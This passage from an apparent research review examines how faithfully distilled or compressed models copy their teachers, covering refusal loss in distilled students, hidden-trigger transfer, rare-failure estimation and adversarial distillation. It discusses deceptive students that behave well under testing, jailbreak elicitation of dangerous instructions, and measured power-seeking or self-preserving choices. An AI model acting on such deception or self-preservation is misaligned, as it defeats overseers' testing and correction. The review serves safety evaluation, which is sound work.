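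Lack of capacity cannot explain the gap between identical networks, because the student could match the teacher perfectly if it had the same weights. When the teacher was a group of networks, making the student larger hardly reduced the gap. Similar gaps appeared with another network design, a much larger image set and film reviews. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if they failed to copy them, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss this failure.

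To test whether the students had seen too few examples or the wrong ones, the researchers trained teachers on half of the images and students on the same half, the other half or both. Agreement still peaked at about 85 percent. The students also failed to match their teachers on the students' own training data. When the training images were randomly rotated, flipped and recoloured, a student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on only 60 percent of them. Yet this student matched its teacher better on test images than some students with higher training agreement, so more varied data helps the student generalise but makes the training problem harder to solve.

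Experiments on a smaller network, ResNet-20, gave the clearest evidence that optimisation is at fault. The student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79 percent of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25 percent or less, but agreement rose to nearly 100 percent when it was 37.5 percent. Gradient descent could not find a perfect solution from an ordinary starting point, even though one existed. The adversarial training loop relies on the same kind of optimisation to train the student on its corrections.

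*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later applied the same agreement measure across a range of dataset sizes, and fidelity was always below 100 percent. But students do learn something specific to their teachers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled classifiers of particle collisions with the same networks trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairings of student and teacher, the distilled network repeated more of the teacher's mistakes.

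A disagreement rate of 20 percent is weak evidence of danger, because one-sided agreement depends on which answers change. The ResNet-20 teacher was wrong on about 29 percent of test images, and its students disagreed with it on 23 percent, so every disagreement could in principle have fallen on an image the teacher got wrong.

### Level scores and changed answers

Compressed language models start much closer to their teachers than distilled students do, because they are copies of the original with coarser or fewer weights. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared such copies with their originals question by question and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across seven benchmarks and six ways of storing the weights with fewer bits, accuracy changed by at most 2 percent, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.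 One 8-bit method caused almost no flips.

The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 20 to 40 percent to the flips on multiple-choice tests. Flips were more common on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, two of the methods flipped 12 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 2 to 4 percent on trivia questions.

Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains and losses nearly cancel using the margin between a model's two most probable options, since a small disturbance can swap them only when the margin is small. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5 percent of this model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

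Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Compression changes 30 of the right answers and about 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of the 53 change to the correct option, the model gains 18 right answers and loses 30, so its score drops by 1.2 percentage points even though 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, somewhat more than a third change to the correct option, which makes the drop smaller.

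Answers also rarely change when the original model chose them by a wide margin, which is somewhat reassuring. This is less reassuring for safety if the original model refuses a dangerous request by only a narrow margin.

Average KL divergence tracks flips well within one benchmark (the rank correlation on MMLU was 0.98), but it can't be converted into a number of changed answers in general. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured divergence and flips at each position in a text. At the same average divergence, fewer tokens changed on GSM8K than on ordinary prose, because most of the divergence on GSM8K was concentrated in a few tokens.

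Some disagreement is also noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that subtracts the flips caused by restarting the model, changing the software that runs it, or grouping its inputs differently. A teacher that picks its answers at random will also sometimes disagree with itself. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) replayed a language model agent 20 times at each of 1,998 recorded decisions. The agent's rate of agreement with its earlier choice, adjusted for how common each action was, was roughly 94 percent with one set of information and 79 percent with another. The study divides the student's agreement by this rate.

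The ratio of the student's agreement with the teacher to the teacher's agreement with itself can exceed 1. If the teacher chooses one of two actions 80 percent of the time, two of its own draws match with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. A student that always takes the more common action matches the teacher 80 percent of the time, even though it never takes the action the teacher chooses the other 20 percent of the time.

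### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Many recent studies of distilled language models measure safety directly. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) is the most useful of them for worst-case agreement because it reports figures for the teacher as well as the students. Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three smaller models on these answers, most of which were refusals, and then tested all four models on 3,150 other harmful prompts. Another model judged which answers were unsafe.

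The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the test prompts. If a student gave unsafe answers to 21.6 percent, then on at least $21.6-3.1=18.5$ percent of the prompts the student's answer was unsafe and the teacher's was not. The last column of the table shows this difference for each student, which is a lower bound on the rate of violations of one-sided agreement.

| Student | Unsafe before distillation | Unsafe after distillation | Unsafe where the teacher was not, at least |
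|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

Training on the teacher's refusals made the students behave less like the teacher. The change for Llama was within the noise between training runs, but the changes for the other two students appeared consistently across repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the harm came from careful, partly helpful answers to borderline requests, which made up about a third of the training data, as classified by one model. Removing these answers lowered the unsafe rate for two of the students. The training adjusted only about 0.5 percent of each student's parameters, so a fuller distillation might give better or worse results.

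Other studies compare the student with the model it was before distillation, so they measure damage from distillation rather than disagreement with the teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled three students on harmless instructions, and all three became easier to attack on most safety benchmarks. The damage was greater when the training text used the standard chat format. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked less private information than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for the ordinary models.

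Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, give a likely reason why safety declines while general performance holds. The texts used for distillation contain few examples that bear on truthfulness or ethics, and a small student uses its limited capacity to learn the most common patterns. Their repair method trains the student on pairs of good and bad answers while penalising changes to its other behaviour. In students distilled from GPT-2, it improved their ethics measure by 5 to 9 percent and worsened the ability to predict text by at most 1.6 percent. The gain is modest and the models are old and small, but the result suggests that some of the loss can be repaired without repeating the distillation.

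Rare behaviour may be especially easy to lose. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' texts picked up little of this habit, while students trained on the teachers' full probabilities could pick up much more. The amount they picked up also depended on how often the trigger appeared in training. Losing a hidden trigger is welcome, but a student might lose its teacher's caution about rare, dangerous requests in the same way, because that caution is also conditional and seldom shows in the teacher's texts.

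### Searching with weighted samples

Test sets of a few thousand prompts can reveal failure rates of 5 or 20 percent but, by the $3/n$ rule, almost nothing about rates of one in a million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate such rates with far fewer runs than random testing needs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the bias. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the student fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the distribution of interest and let $q$ be the biased one. Then

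$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[F(x)=1]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

Suppose the student fails on a phrase that appears in one in a million ordinary messages but in one in ten messages drawn from $q$. Each failure then has weight $10^{-6}/10^{-1}=10^{-5}$. A thousand draws from $q$ yield about 100 failures, so the estimate is about $100\times10^{-5}/1000=10^{-6}$, which matches the true failure rate. Random testing would need millions of draws to estimate this rate.

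Wu and Hilton tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. A model "failed" when it ranked a particular target token first. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They chose target tokens whose true probability of being ranked first was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as measured with about four billion runs per distribution. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs. One version built $q$ by using gradients to favour tokens that raised the target's score, and another built it by moving through the space of inputs, replacing one token at a time.

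The method has to find failing inputs before it can weight them, so it is at least as hard as the adversary's search. It can also go wrong without any warning if $q$ covers only some of the failures. Suppose a student has two kinds of failure, each with a true probability of one in a million, and $q$ produces the first kind in a tenth of draws but the second in only one draw in 100 million. In 10,000 draws, the second kind almost certainly never appears, and the estimate is half the true failure rate. If it does appear once, it has a weight of 100, and the estimate rises to about 1 percent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this under-coverage as a central difficulty in designing $q$.

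That study and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) apply importance sampling to full answers. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model would answer it harmfully. The first obtains $q$ by altering the model's weights, and the second by steering its internal activations towards harmful output. These methods are not restricted to single tokens, but they give a rate for one prompt and do not estimate how many prompts are dangerous.

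### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation tries to estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. Wu and Hilton's main version works as follows.

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record its activations just before the output layer.
2. Split each activation into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, choosing the split so that the two are uncorrelated.
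3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations.
4. Report the share of these that would make the model output the target.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough in principle to see one-in-a-billion events. The third step is the weak one, because uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. If two parts never take extreme values together in reality, recombining them creates apparent failures that cannot happen.

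This risk can be worth accepting, for example when a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling estimates the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives the right answer, one in $2^{256}$.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat random testing. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially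 for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold. If one activation in ten passes each of eight thresholds, the estimate is $10^{-8}$. The results were less biased than those of simple extrapolation but more scattered, with some severe underestimates on strings of hexadecimal characters, where the assumed distribution of activations had the wrong tails. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation scored better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating seems the better error for a safety test, since an estimate of zero could not distinguish a dangerous student from a safe one.

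Engineers could use any of these methods to measure distillation by counting each disagreement with the teacher as a failure. Importance sampling would then require the teacher's answer for every sample. Both approaches would also have to work on whole conversations, where nobody has yet checked them against known probabilities this small.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a model that refuses a request may comply if asked often enough. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, which gives a graded measure of risk even when every sampled answer is a refusal.

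Their method ranks the test queries by this probability and extrapolates the top of the ranking. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the theory of extreme values suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)\approx a\log n+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest values in the test and use the fit to estimate $Q(n)$ for a larger $n$. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $e^{-8}$, or 0.03 percent. The exponent shrinks by a fifth each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability near $e^{-5.12}$, or 0.6 percent.

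In the main tests, the researchers gave several Claude models machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

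Jones and colleagues also examined whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average.

The experiments' largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and a line fitted to only ten data points can easily be wrong. The method also needs queries that come partway to failure. If a student misbehaves only on a secret phrase, the elicitation probability can be practically zero for every query without it, so the test queries can't be used to predict the jump in probability when the phrase appears. The experiments also didn't include attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers.

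### Calculating instead of sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to make estimates without assuming that a network's unseen behaviour resembles what testers have seen. A deceptive student could behave well on every sample, so a trustworthy estimate would have to come from the weights. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic but has no exact definition of the word.

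*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple class of networks without running them on any inputs. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The MLPs in the paper have random weights and take normally distributed random numbers as input. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer transforms it. It describes each layer's activations by their averages, their covariances and, in versions that need more computation, further terms for departures from a normal distribution. The averages it computes for the final layer are the estimate.

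In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was larger for rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30 percent, whereas that many samples would almost always have included no such event.

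Wu and colleagues also used the method for distillation. They trained a student eight units wide to match a random teacher 16 units wide by lowering the calculated average disagreement. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The potential advantage is that the calculated average includes disasters that ordinary training misses because no sample contains them. If the loss from such a disaster is large enough, the student will learn to avoid it.

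Trained networks are the obstacle because training adds structure to the weights that the random-network calculation ignores. Wu and colleagues suspect this structure already slowed their student. ARC hopes to watch training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and pass it to the estimator as advice. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. No estimate of this kind exists for any language model in use.

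### When the inputs change

Like the bounds from clean test records, each of these numbers holds for only one distribution of inputs. A student's 80 percent agreement on CIFAR-100 applies to photographs like those in CIFAR-100, and a forecast for 90,000 queries applies to more queries from the same source. ARC is willing to learn the distribution of real inputs from samples, on the grounds that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to deceive, though this reasoning does not cover inputs from hostile users.

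Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. Most of its inputs would be strange, and a student would harmlessly disagree with its teacher on many of them, so the estimate would have to count only catastrophes too specific to happen by accident. If no input is more than a billion times as common in deployment as in the wide distribution, a failure rate of $10^{-15}$ on the wide distribution guarantees a rate of at most one in a million in deployment.

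The smallest probabilities in their tests were around $10^{-9}$. If a hostile user repeats a random 100-bit trigger, that input has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ under a uniform distribution, and an estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero.

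## Experiments that search for disagreement between student and teacher

When failures are too rare to sample, engineers have to search for them. Researchers working on image classifiers have done this since 2019 under the name adversarial distillation. They alter a photograph slightly until the student gets it wrong, then train the student on the teacher's answer. Most of them copied a robust teacher only as a way to get small networks that resist attackers.

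The studies of altered photographs below measure clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that a network labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them. Both compare the student with the true label. Assessing worst-case agreement requires the largest disagreement with the teacher that a search can still find after training, and none of these studies reports it.

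Robust accuracies give a lower bound on one kind of disagreement. If attacks fail to fool the teacher on 57 percent of images and the student on 50 percent, then on at least 7 percent of images they find a small change that fools the student but none that fools the teacher.

### Attacking the student

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the simplest method, known as ARD. For each training image, it works as follows.

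1. Run the stepping search of Mądry and colleagues for ten steps to increase the student's error on the correct label. No colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels.
2. Look up the teacher's probabilities for the original image.
3. Adjust the student so that its probabilities on the altered image move towards the teacher's probabilities on the original.

Write $S_\theta(x)$ and $T(x)$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities on image $x$, and $d$ for the KL divergence between them. The objective is

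$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[d\big(S_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,T(x)\big)\Big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\,-\log S_\theta(x+\delta)_y$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $S_\theta(\cdot)_y$ is the probability the student gives it, and $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change. The full formula can also include an ordinary loss on the correct labels, but in most experiments Goldblum and colleagues gave that loss no weight.

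The ARD experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-100. One teacher was a large network already trained to resist attacks, with 84.9 percent clean and 56.6 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The student had 5 percent as many parameters. After ordinary distillation on unaltered images, it reached 85.6 percent clean accuracy, slightly above the teacher, but only 21.7 percent robust accuracy. So on at least 34.9 percent of the test images, some small change fooled the student but not the teacher, a difference the clean accuracies did not reveal.

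ARD raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.4 percent, which cut that minimum from 35 to 6 percent, but it lowered clean accuracy by three points. The same small network reached 46.9 percent robust accuracy with adversarial training and no teacher. Stronger attacks barely lowered the ARD student's robust accuracy, which was still 50.0 percent with 1,000 attack steps instead of 20, and 50.3 percent with 100 random restarts.

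On CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation from a robust teacher gave a student with 1.3 percent robust accuracy. ARD gave 27.6 percent, close to the teacher's 28.4 percent. This is the best evidence for the basic loop, because the search found failures that ordinary images do not reveal and training then removed most of them.

However, ARD trains the student to give the teacher's answer for the original image on every altered version nearby, rather than to agree with the teacher on the altered versions themselves. In one experiment, an ordinary teacher had 94.8 percent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, yet its ARD student had 44.6 percent robust accuracy. A perfect copy of the teacher would have had none. For at least 44.6 percent of the test images, then, the student apparently gets right some altered version that the teacher gets wrong.

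This departure is welcome for photographs, but it would be a mistake wherever a small change matters, such as moving the decimal point in a prescription.

### Searching for the greatest disagreement

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, search for disagreement directly. Their method, AdaAD, runs both networks on each altered image and moves the image in the direction that drives their answers apart. The student then trains on the teacher's answer to that same altered image:

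$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d\big(S_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the teacher assigns a 90 percent probability to a photograph showing a cat but only 60 percent after a small change, and the student also assigns 60 percent after the change. ARD trains the student towards 90 percent, which creates a disagreement, while AdaAD doesn't change the student because it already matches the teacher. AdaAD's objective is the worst-case objective for a student and teacher, except that it still averages over images, as the objective of Mądry and colleagues does.

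On CIFAR-10, the teacher had 86.0 percent clean accuracy and 57.7 percent robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 student trained with AdaAD reached 85.6 and 51.4 percent, while a student trained with ARD reached 84.0 and 48.1 percent. The robust figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks that is harder to resist than the stepping attack alone. On CIFAR-100, the AdaAD student had 62.2 percent clean accuracy, better than all the earlier methods, but its robust accuracy of 26.7 percent was a percentage point below the best of them.

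AdaAD can also search further from each image. When Huang and colleagues raised the permitted change during training from 8 to 32 levels, the student's clean accuracy stayed almost the same and its robust accuracy against 8-level attacks rose to 54.2 percent. With the same increase, the earlier methods fell below 60 percent clean and 40 percent robust accuracy. This is probably because the teacher's answers vary over such a wide neighbourhood, so giving one fixed answer throughout it is much harder for a student than following the teacher from point to point.

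At every training step, AdaAD estimates the largest disagreement between student and teacher near an image. Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, although they could have run the same search on the test images after training and reported the disagreement that remained. Without that measurement, readers can't tell whether the worst remaining disagreements are mild or complete reversals.

Goldblum and colleagues had already tried AdaAD's two changes separately. Training on the teacher's answers to the altered images lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Attacking by KL divergence instead of by the student's error lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robust accuracy. AdaAD makes both changes together, which may be why it succeeds. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) supports this explanation, since AdaAD's robustness dropped sharply when its search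 attacked only the student and the rest of the method stayed the same.

However, AdaAD has to query the teacher at every step of the search. With 200 passes through 50,000 images and ten steps per image, it needs 100 million evaluations of the teacher. A teacher that took a minute per answer would need about 190 years. With ARD, engineers can collect the teacher's answers to the original images before training starts. This would take the same teacher about five weeks if they used only one version of each image. AdaAD also needs the teacher's gradient, the rate at which its answer changes with each colour value, and a group of people acting as the teacher cannot supply one.

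Two later methods reduce this cost. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) replaces the teacher during the search with a linear approximation around each image,

$$T(x+\delta)\approx T(x)+\nabla T(x)\,\delta$$

which made the search almost four times faster with comparable robustness. Networks trained to resist attacks are nearly linear over such short distances, so the approximation loses little. It would miss a teacher's sudden change of answer at one isolated point, however.

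*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* instead trains the student to match the teacher's gradient as well as its answers. If both match at $x$, the two networks agree approximately at every nearby point. With this addition, training on inputs found by attacking only the student produced more robust students than the original AdaAD. The paper's comparison again measures accuracy under attack, but not how well matching gradients at $x$ makes the two networks agree at the worst nearby input.

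### Teachers that fail on their students' inputs

All these methods rely on the teacher giving good answers on or near the images the adversary finds. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that the teacher's accuracy on its student's adversarial images kept falling during training. The teacher had learned to resist attacks on itself, but as the student improved, attacks on the student became harder and produced images the teacher had not been trained on.

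The risk that an adversary will favour inputs on which the teacher is unreliable is therefore real, and it grows as training succeeds.

Zhu and colleagues divide the images into three groups. If the teacher is right about both the original and the altered image, the student should trust it. If the teacher is right only about the original, the student should trust it partly. If the teacher is wrong about both, the student should rely on its own answer. Their method, introspective adversarial distillation, applies this principle through a sliding weight. The version based on ARD minimises

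$$d\big(S(\tilde x),T(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,d\big(S(\tilde x),S(x)\big),\qquad \alpha=\big(T(\tilde x)_y\big)^{0.1}$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image and $T(\tilde x)_y$ is the probability the teacher gives to its correct label. The second term pulls the student's answer on the altered image towards its own answer on the original. If the teacher gives the correct label 90 percent, this term has a weight of about 0.01. If the teacher gives it 1 percent, the weight is 0.37. The formula is gentler than the principle, because the teacher's term keeps its full weight even when the teacher is wrong.

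The gains were small. On CIFAR-10, the teacher had 46.7 percent robust accuracy, and a student of the same design reached 48.1 percent with ARD and 48.7 percent with the introspective version, with a loss of one point in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had 21.6 percent robust accuracy, and the student reached 23.3 percent with ARD and 23.7 percent with the introspective version.

Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, correct the teacher's predictions instead. If the teacher gives a picture of a cat 60 percent for "dog" and 30 percent for "cat", they swap the two numbers before training the student on them. They also don't attack images that the teacher gets wrong without an attack. On CIFAR-10, their method's robust accuracy was 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points higher than AdaAD's, depending on the networks.

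Both remedies work only on inputs whose correct label is already known. They also encourage the student to depart from the teacher. That suits a project that aims for accuracy, but it removes the reason for having a trusted teacher, which was to supply answers for inputs that nobody had labelled.

### Why a better teacher can give a worse student

A more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student. For example, *MMARD* (2025) reports that students trained with existing methods did worse under two stronger teachers. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the problem to training images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly.

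Researchers trained 60 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each. For each design, they counted the training images that all 60 networks misclassified under attack. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for the small MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest design. Larger networks could learn most of these images, so the images were not simply faulty.

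A short calculation shows why a confident teacher does damage on such images. Take a problem with two answers. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the correct answer, $z$ the student's score for it, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the student's probability. The slope of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dz}=\sigma(z)-q$$

A student that cannot detect the relevant feature starts with a score $z$ near 0, where $\sigma(z)$ is one half. If the teacher's probability $q$ is also one half, the slope is zero and training does not change the score. If $q$ is close to 1, the slope is close to $-\tfrac12$ and training keeps pushing the score up. The student can raise it only by memorising accidental noise in that image. An attacker can then add the same noise to a new image to push the student toward a wrong answer.

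Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer student network that is assumed to be unable to use one of the two features in the data. The student learns the other feature whether the teacher is confident or unsure. On new examples that contain the learned feature, the student's error under attack tends to zero if the teacher was unsure, but is at least about one half, no better than guessing, if the teacher was confident.

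Their experiments on real images agree with the theory. They compared two robust teachers by the entropy of their answers to the unlearnable images. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for ten categories it runs from 0 to about 2.3. Averaged over five distillation methods, students reached 40.7 percent robust accuracy with a teacher whose entropy was 0.06, and 50.6 percent with a teacher whose entropy was 1.88. The teachers also differed in size, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. For example, students trained with AdaAD scored 40.5 percent with one teacher and 52.1 percent with the other.

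The result also suggests that demanding full agreement is risky. A small student cannot match a confident teacher on every input, and training it to do so on inputs it cannot handle can make it less reliable on others. One-sided agreement would reduce this risk because it lets the student remain unsure. Lee and Chung's experiments again measured robust accuracy, so they do not show whether the unsure teacher's students agreed with it in the worst case.

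### Separate inputs for student and teacher

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, propose a method called CGARD that looks for two altered versions of each image at once. One is hard for the student and the other is easy for the teacher:

$$\max_{x_S,\,x_T}\;D\big(S(x_S),\,T(x_T)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\log T(x_T)_y\le-\log T(x)_y$$

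Both versions must stay within the permitted distance of the original image $x$. $D$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The constraint requires the teacher to give the correct label at least as much probability on $x_T$ as on $x$. Whenever a step breaks this constraint, the method resets $x_T$ to $x$ and continues. The student then trains on its hard version $x_S$, with 70 percent of the weight on the teacher's output for $x_S$ and 30 percent on the teacher's output for $x_T$.

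The paper reruns the main earlier methods with the same teacher, which had 84.8 percent clean accuracy and 54.3 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 students. The "stored-answer search" is an intermediate method that alters an image to move the student's answer away from the teacher's answer on the original.

| Method | What the adversary increases | What the student trains on | Clean | Robust |
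|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | Student's error on the label | Label | 82.5% | 48.0% |
| ARD | Student's error on the label | Teacher's answer to the original | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Introspective distillation | Student's error on the label | Teacher's answer and the student's own | 82.8% | 50.1% |
| Stored-answer search | Gap between student on altered image and teacher on original | Teacher's answer to the original | 83.0% | 51.5% |
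| AdaAD | Gap between student and teacher on the same altered image | Teacher's answer to the altered image | 84.3% | 52.0% |
| CGARD | Gap between student and teacher on two altered images | Teacher's answers to both | 83.0% | 52.5% |

CGARD leads AdaAD by 0.44 points, or 44 of 10,000 test images, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. Searching for the two versions together does seem to matter, since finding the teacher's version first and then attacking the student gave 51.0 percent.

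This comparison favors the direct search for disagreement less than Huang and colleagues' results did. AdaAD beat the stored-answer search in this table, but the stored-answer search gave the more robust student in the paper's other three combinations of student and dataset. The stored-answer search also doesn't run the teacher during the search, so a slow teacher would not delay it. CGARD departs further from a direct search for disagreement because the student and teacher answer different inputs, so the gap between their answers doesn't measure disagreement on the same input. The CGARD paper also reports only accuracies.

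### Inventing inputs from nothing

The methods so far search only very close to known photographs, in regions about as small as those that certificates cover. A generator, which is a network that turns random numbers into an image, can search more widely. An adversary can train it to produce images on which student and teacher disagree. Researchers developed such generators because companies often release a trained network without its training data.

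Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, set up an alternating game:

1. Feed random numbers $z$ to the generator $G$, which produces a batch of images.
2. Adjust the generator once so that the KL divergence from teacher to student on such images increases.
3. Adjust the student ten times so that the divergence on the batch decreases.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, 80,000 times for CIFAR-10.

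In a formula, with $\phi$ for the generator's parameters, the game is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(G_\phi(z))\,\|\,S_\theta(G_\phi(z))\big)\Big]$$

The student gets more turns than the generator so that it can catch up on each batch, which forces the generator to look for disagreement elsewhere. The student's accuracy fell significantly with reverse KL. Forward KL makes the student spread its probability over many answers, and Micaelli and Storkey found that this made it harder for the generator to fool the student.

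On CIFAR-10, a student trained only on the generator's images reached 83.7 percent accuracy, compared with 94.7 percent for its teacher. The same small network reached 91.0 percent when trained on all the real images. A student with about three times as many parameters reached 89.7 percent using generated images. On the simpler task of recognizing house numbers in street photographs, the student reached 94.1 percent with generated images and 95.9 percent with all the real ones.

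Early in training, the generated images looked like coarse textures. After about a tenth of the run, most were fine patterns that mean nothing to people. On these images, the teacher gave its top class an average probability of 0.8, while the student gave its own top class about 0.3. The generator was therefore finding real differences between the two models, and correcting them taught the student to recognise animals and vehicles. Micaelli and Storkey had worried that a generator would get lost in the vast space of meaningless images. They suggest this didn't happen because the teacher gives nearly all plain noise the same label, which is easy for a student to copy, so the generator has to look beyond plain noise to find disagreements.

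Micaelli and Storkey also come closest among the image studies to measuring agreement where it is likely to fail. They start from a test image that both networks label alike, alter it step by step until one network changes its answer, and record both networks' probabilities along the way. By this measure, the student trained on invented images matched its teacher much better than a student trained on real ones. A less accurate student can thus match its teacher more closely near the points where answers change. But the alterations are chosen to change one network's answer rather than to maximize disagreement, so this is still not a worst-case measurement.

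*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar game, in which the generator and student are both trained on the average absolute difference between the teacher's and student's outputs. The gradients of KL divergence and squared error shrink as the student approaches the teacher, which leaves the generator with almost no training signal. The absolute difference keeps a constant slope however small the gap becomes. The table gives the accuracy of students trained with and without the original data.

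| Dataset | Teacher | Student, original data | Student, generator | Student, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% | 1.5% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 76.6% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 1.0% |

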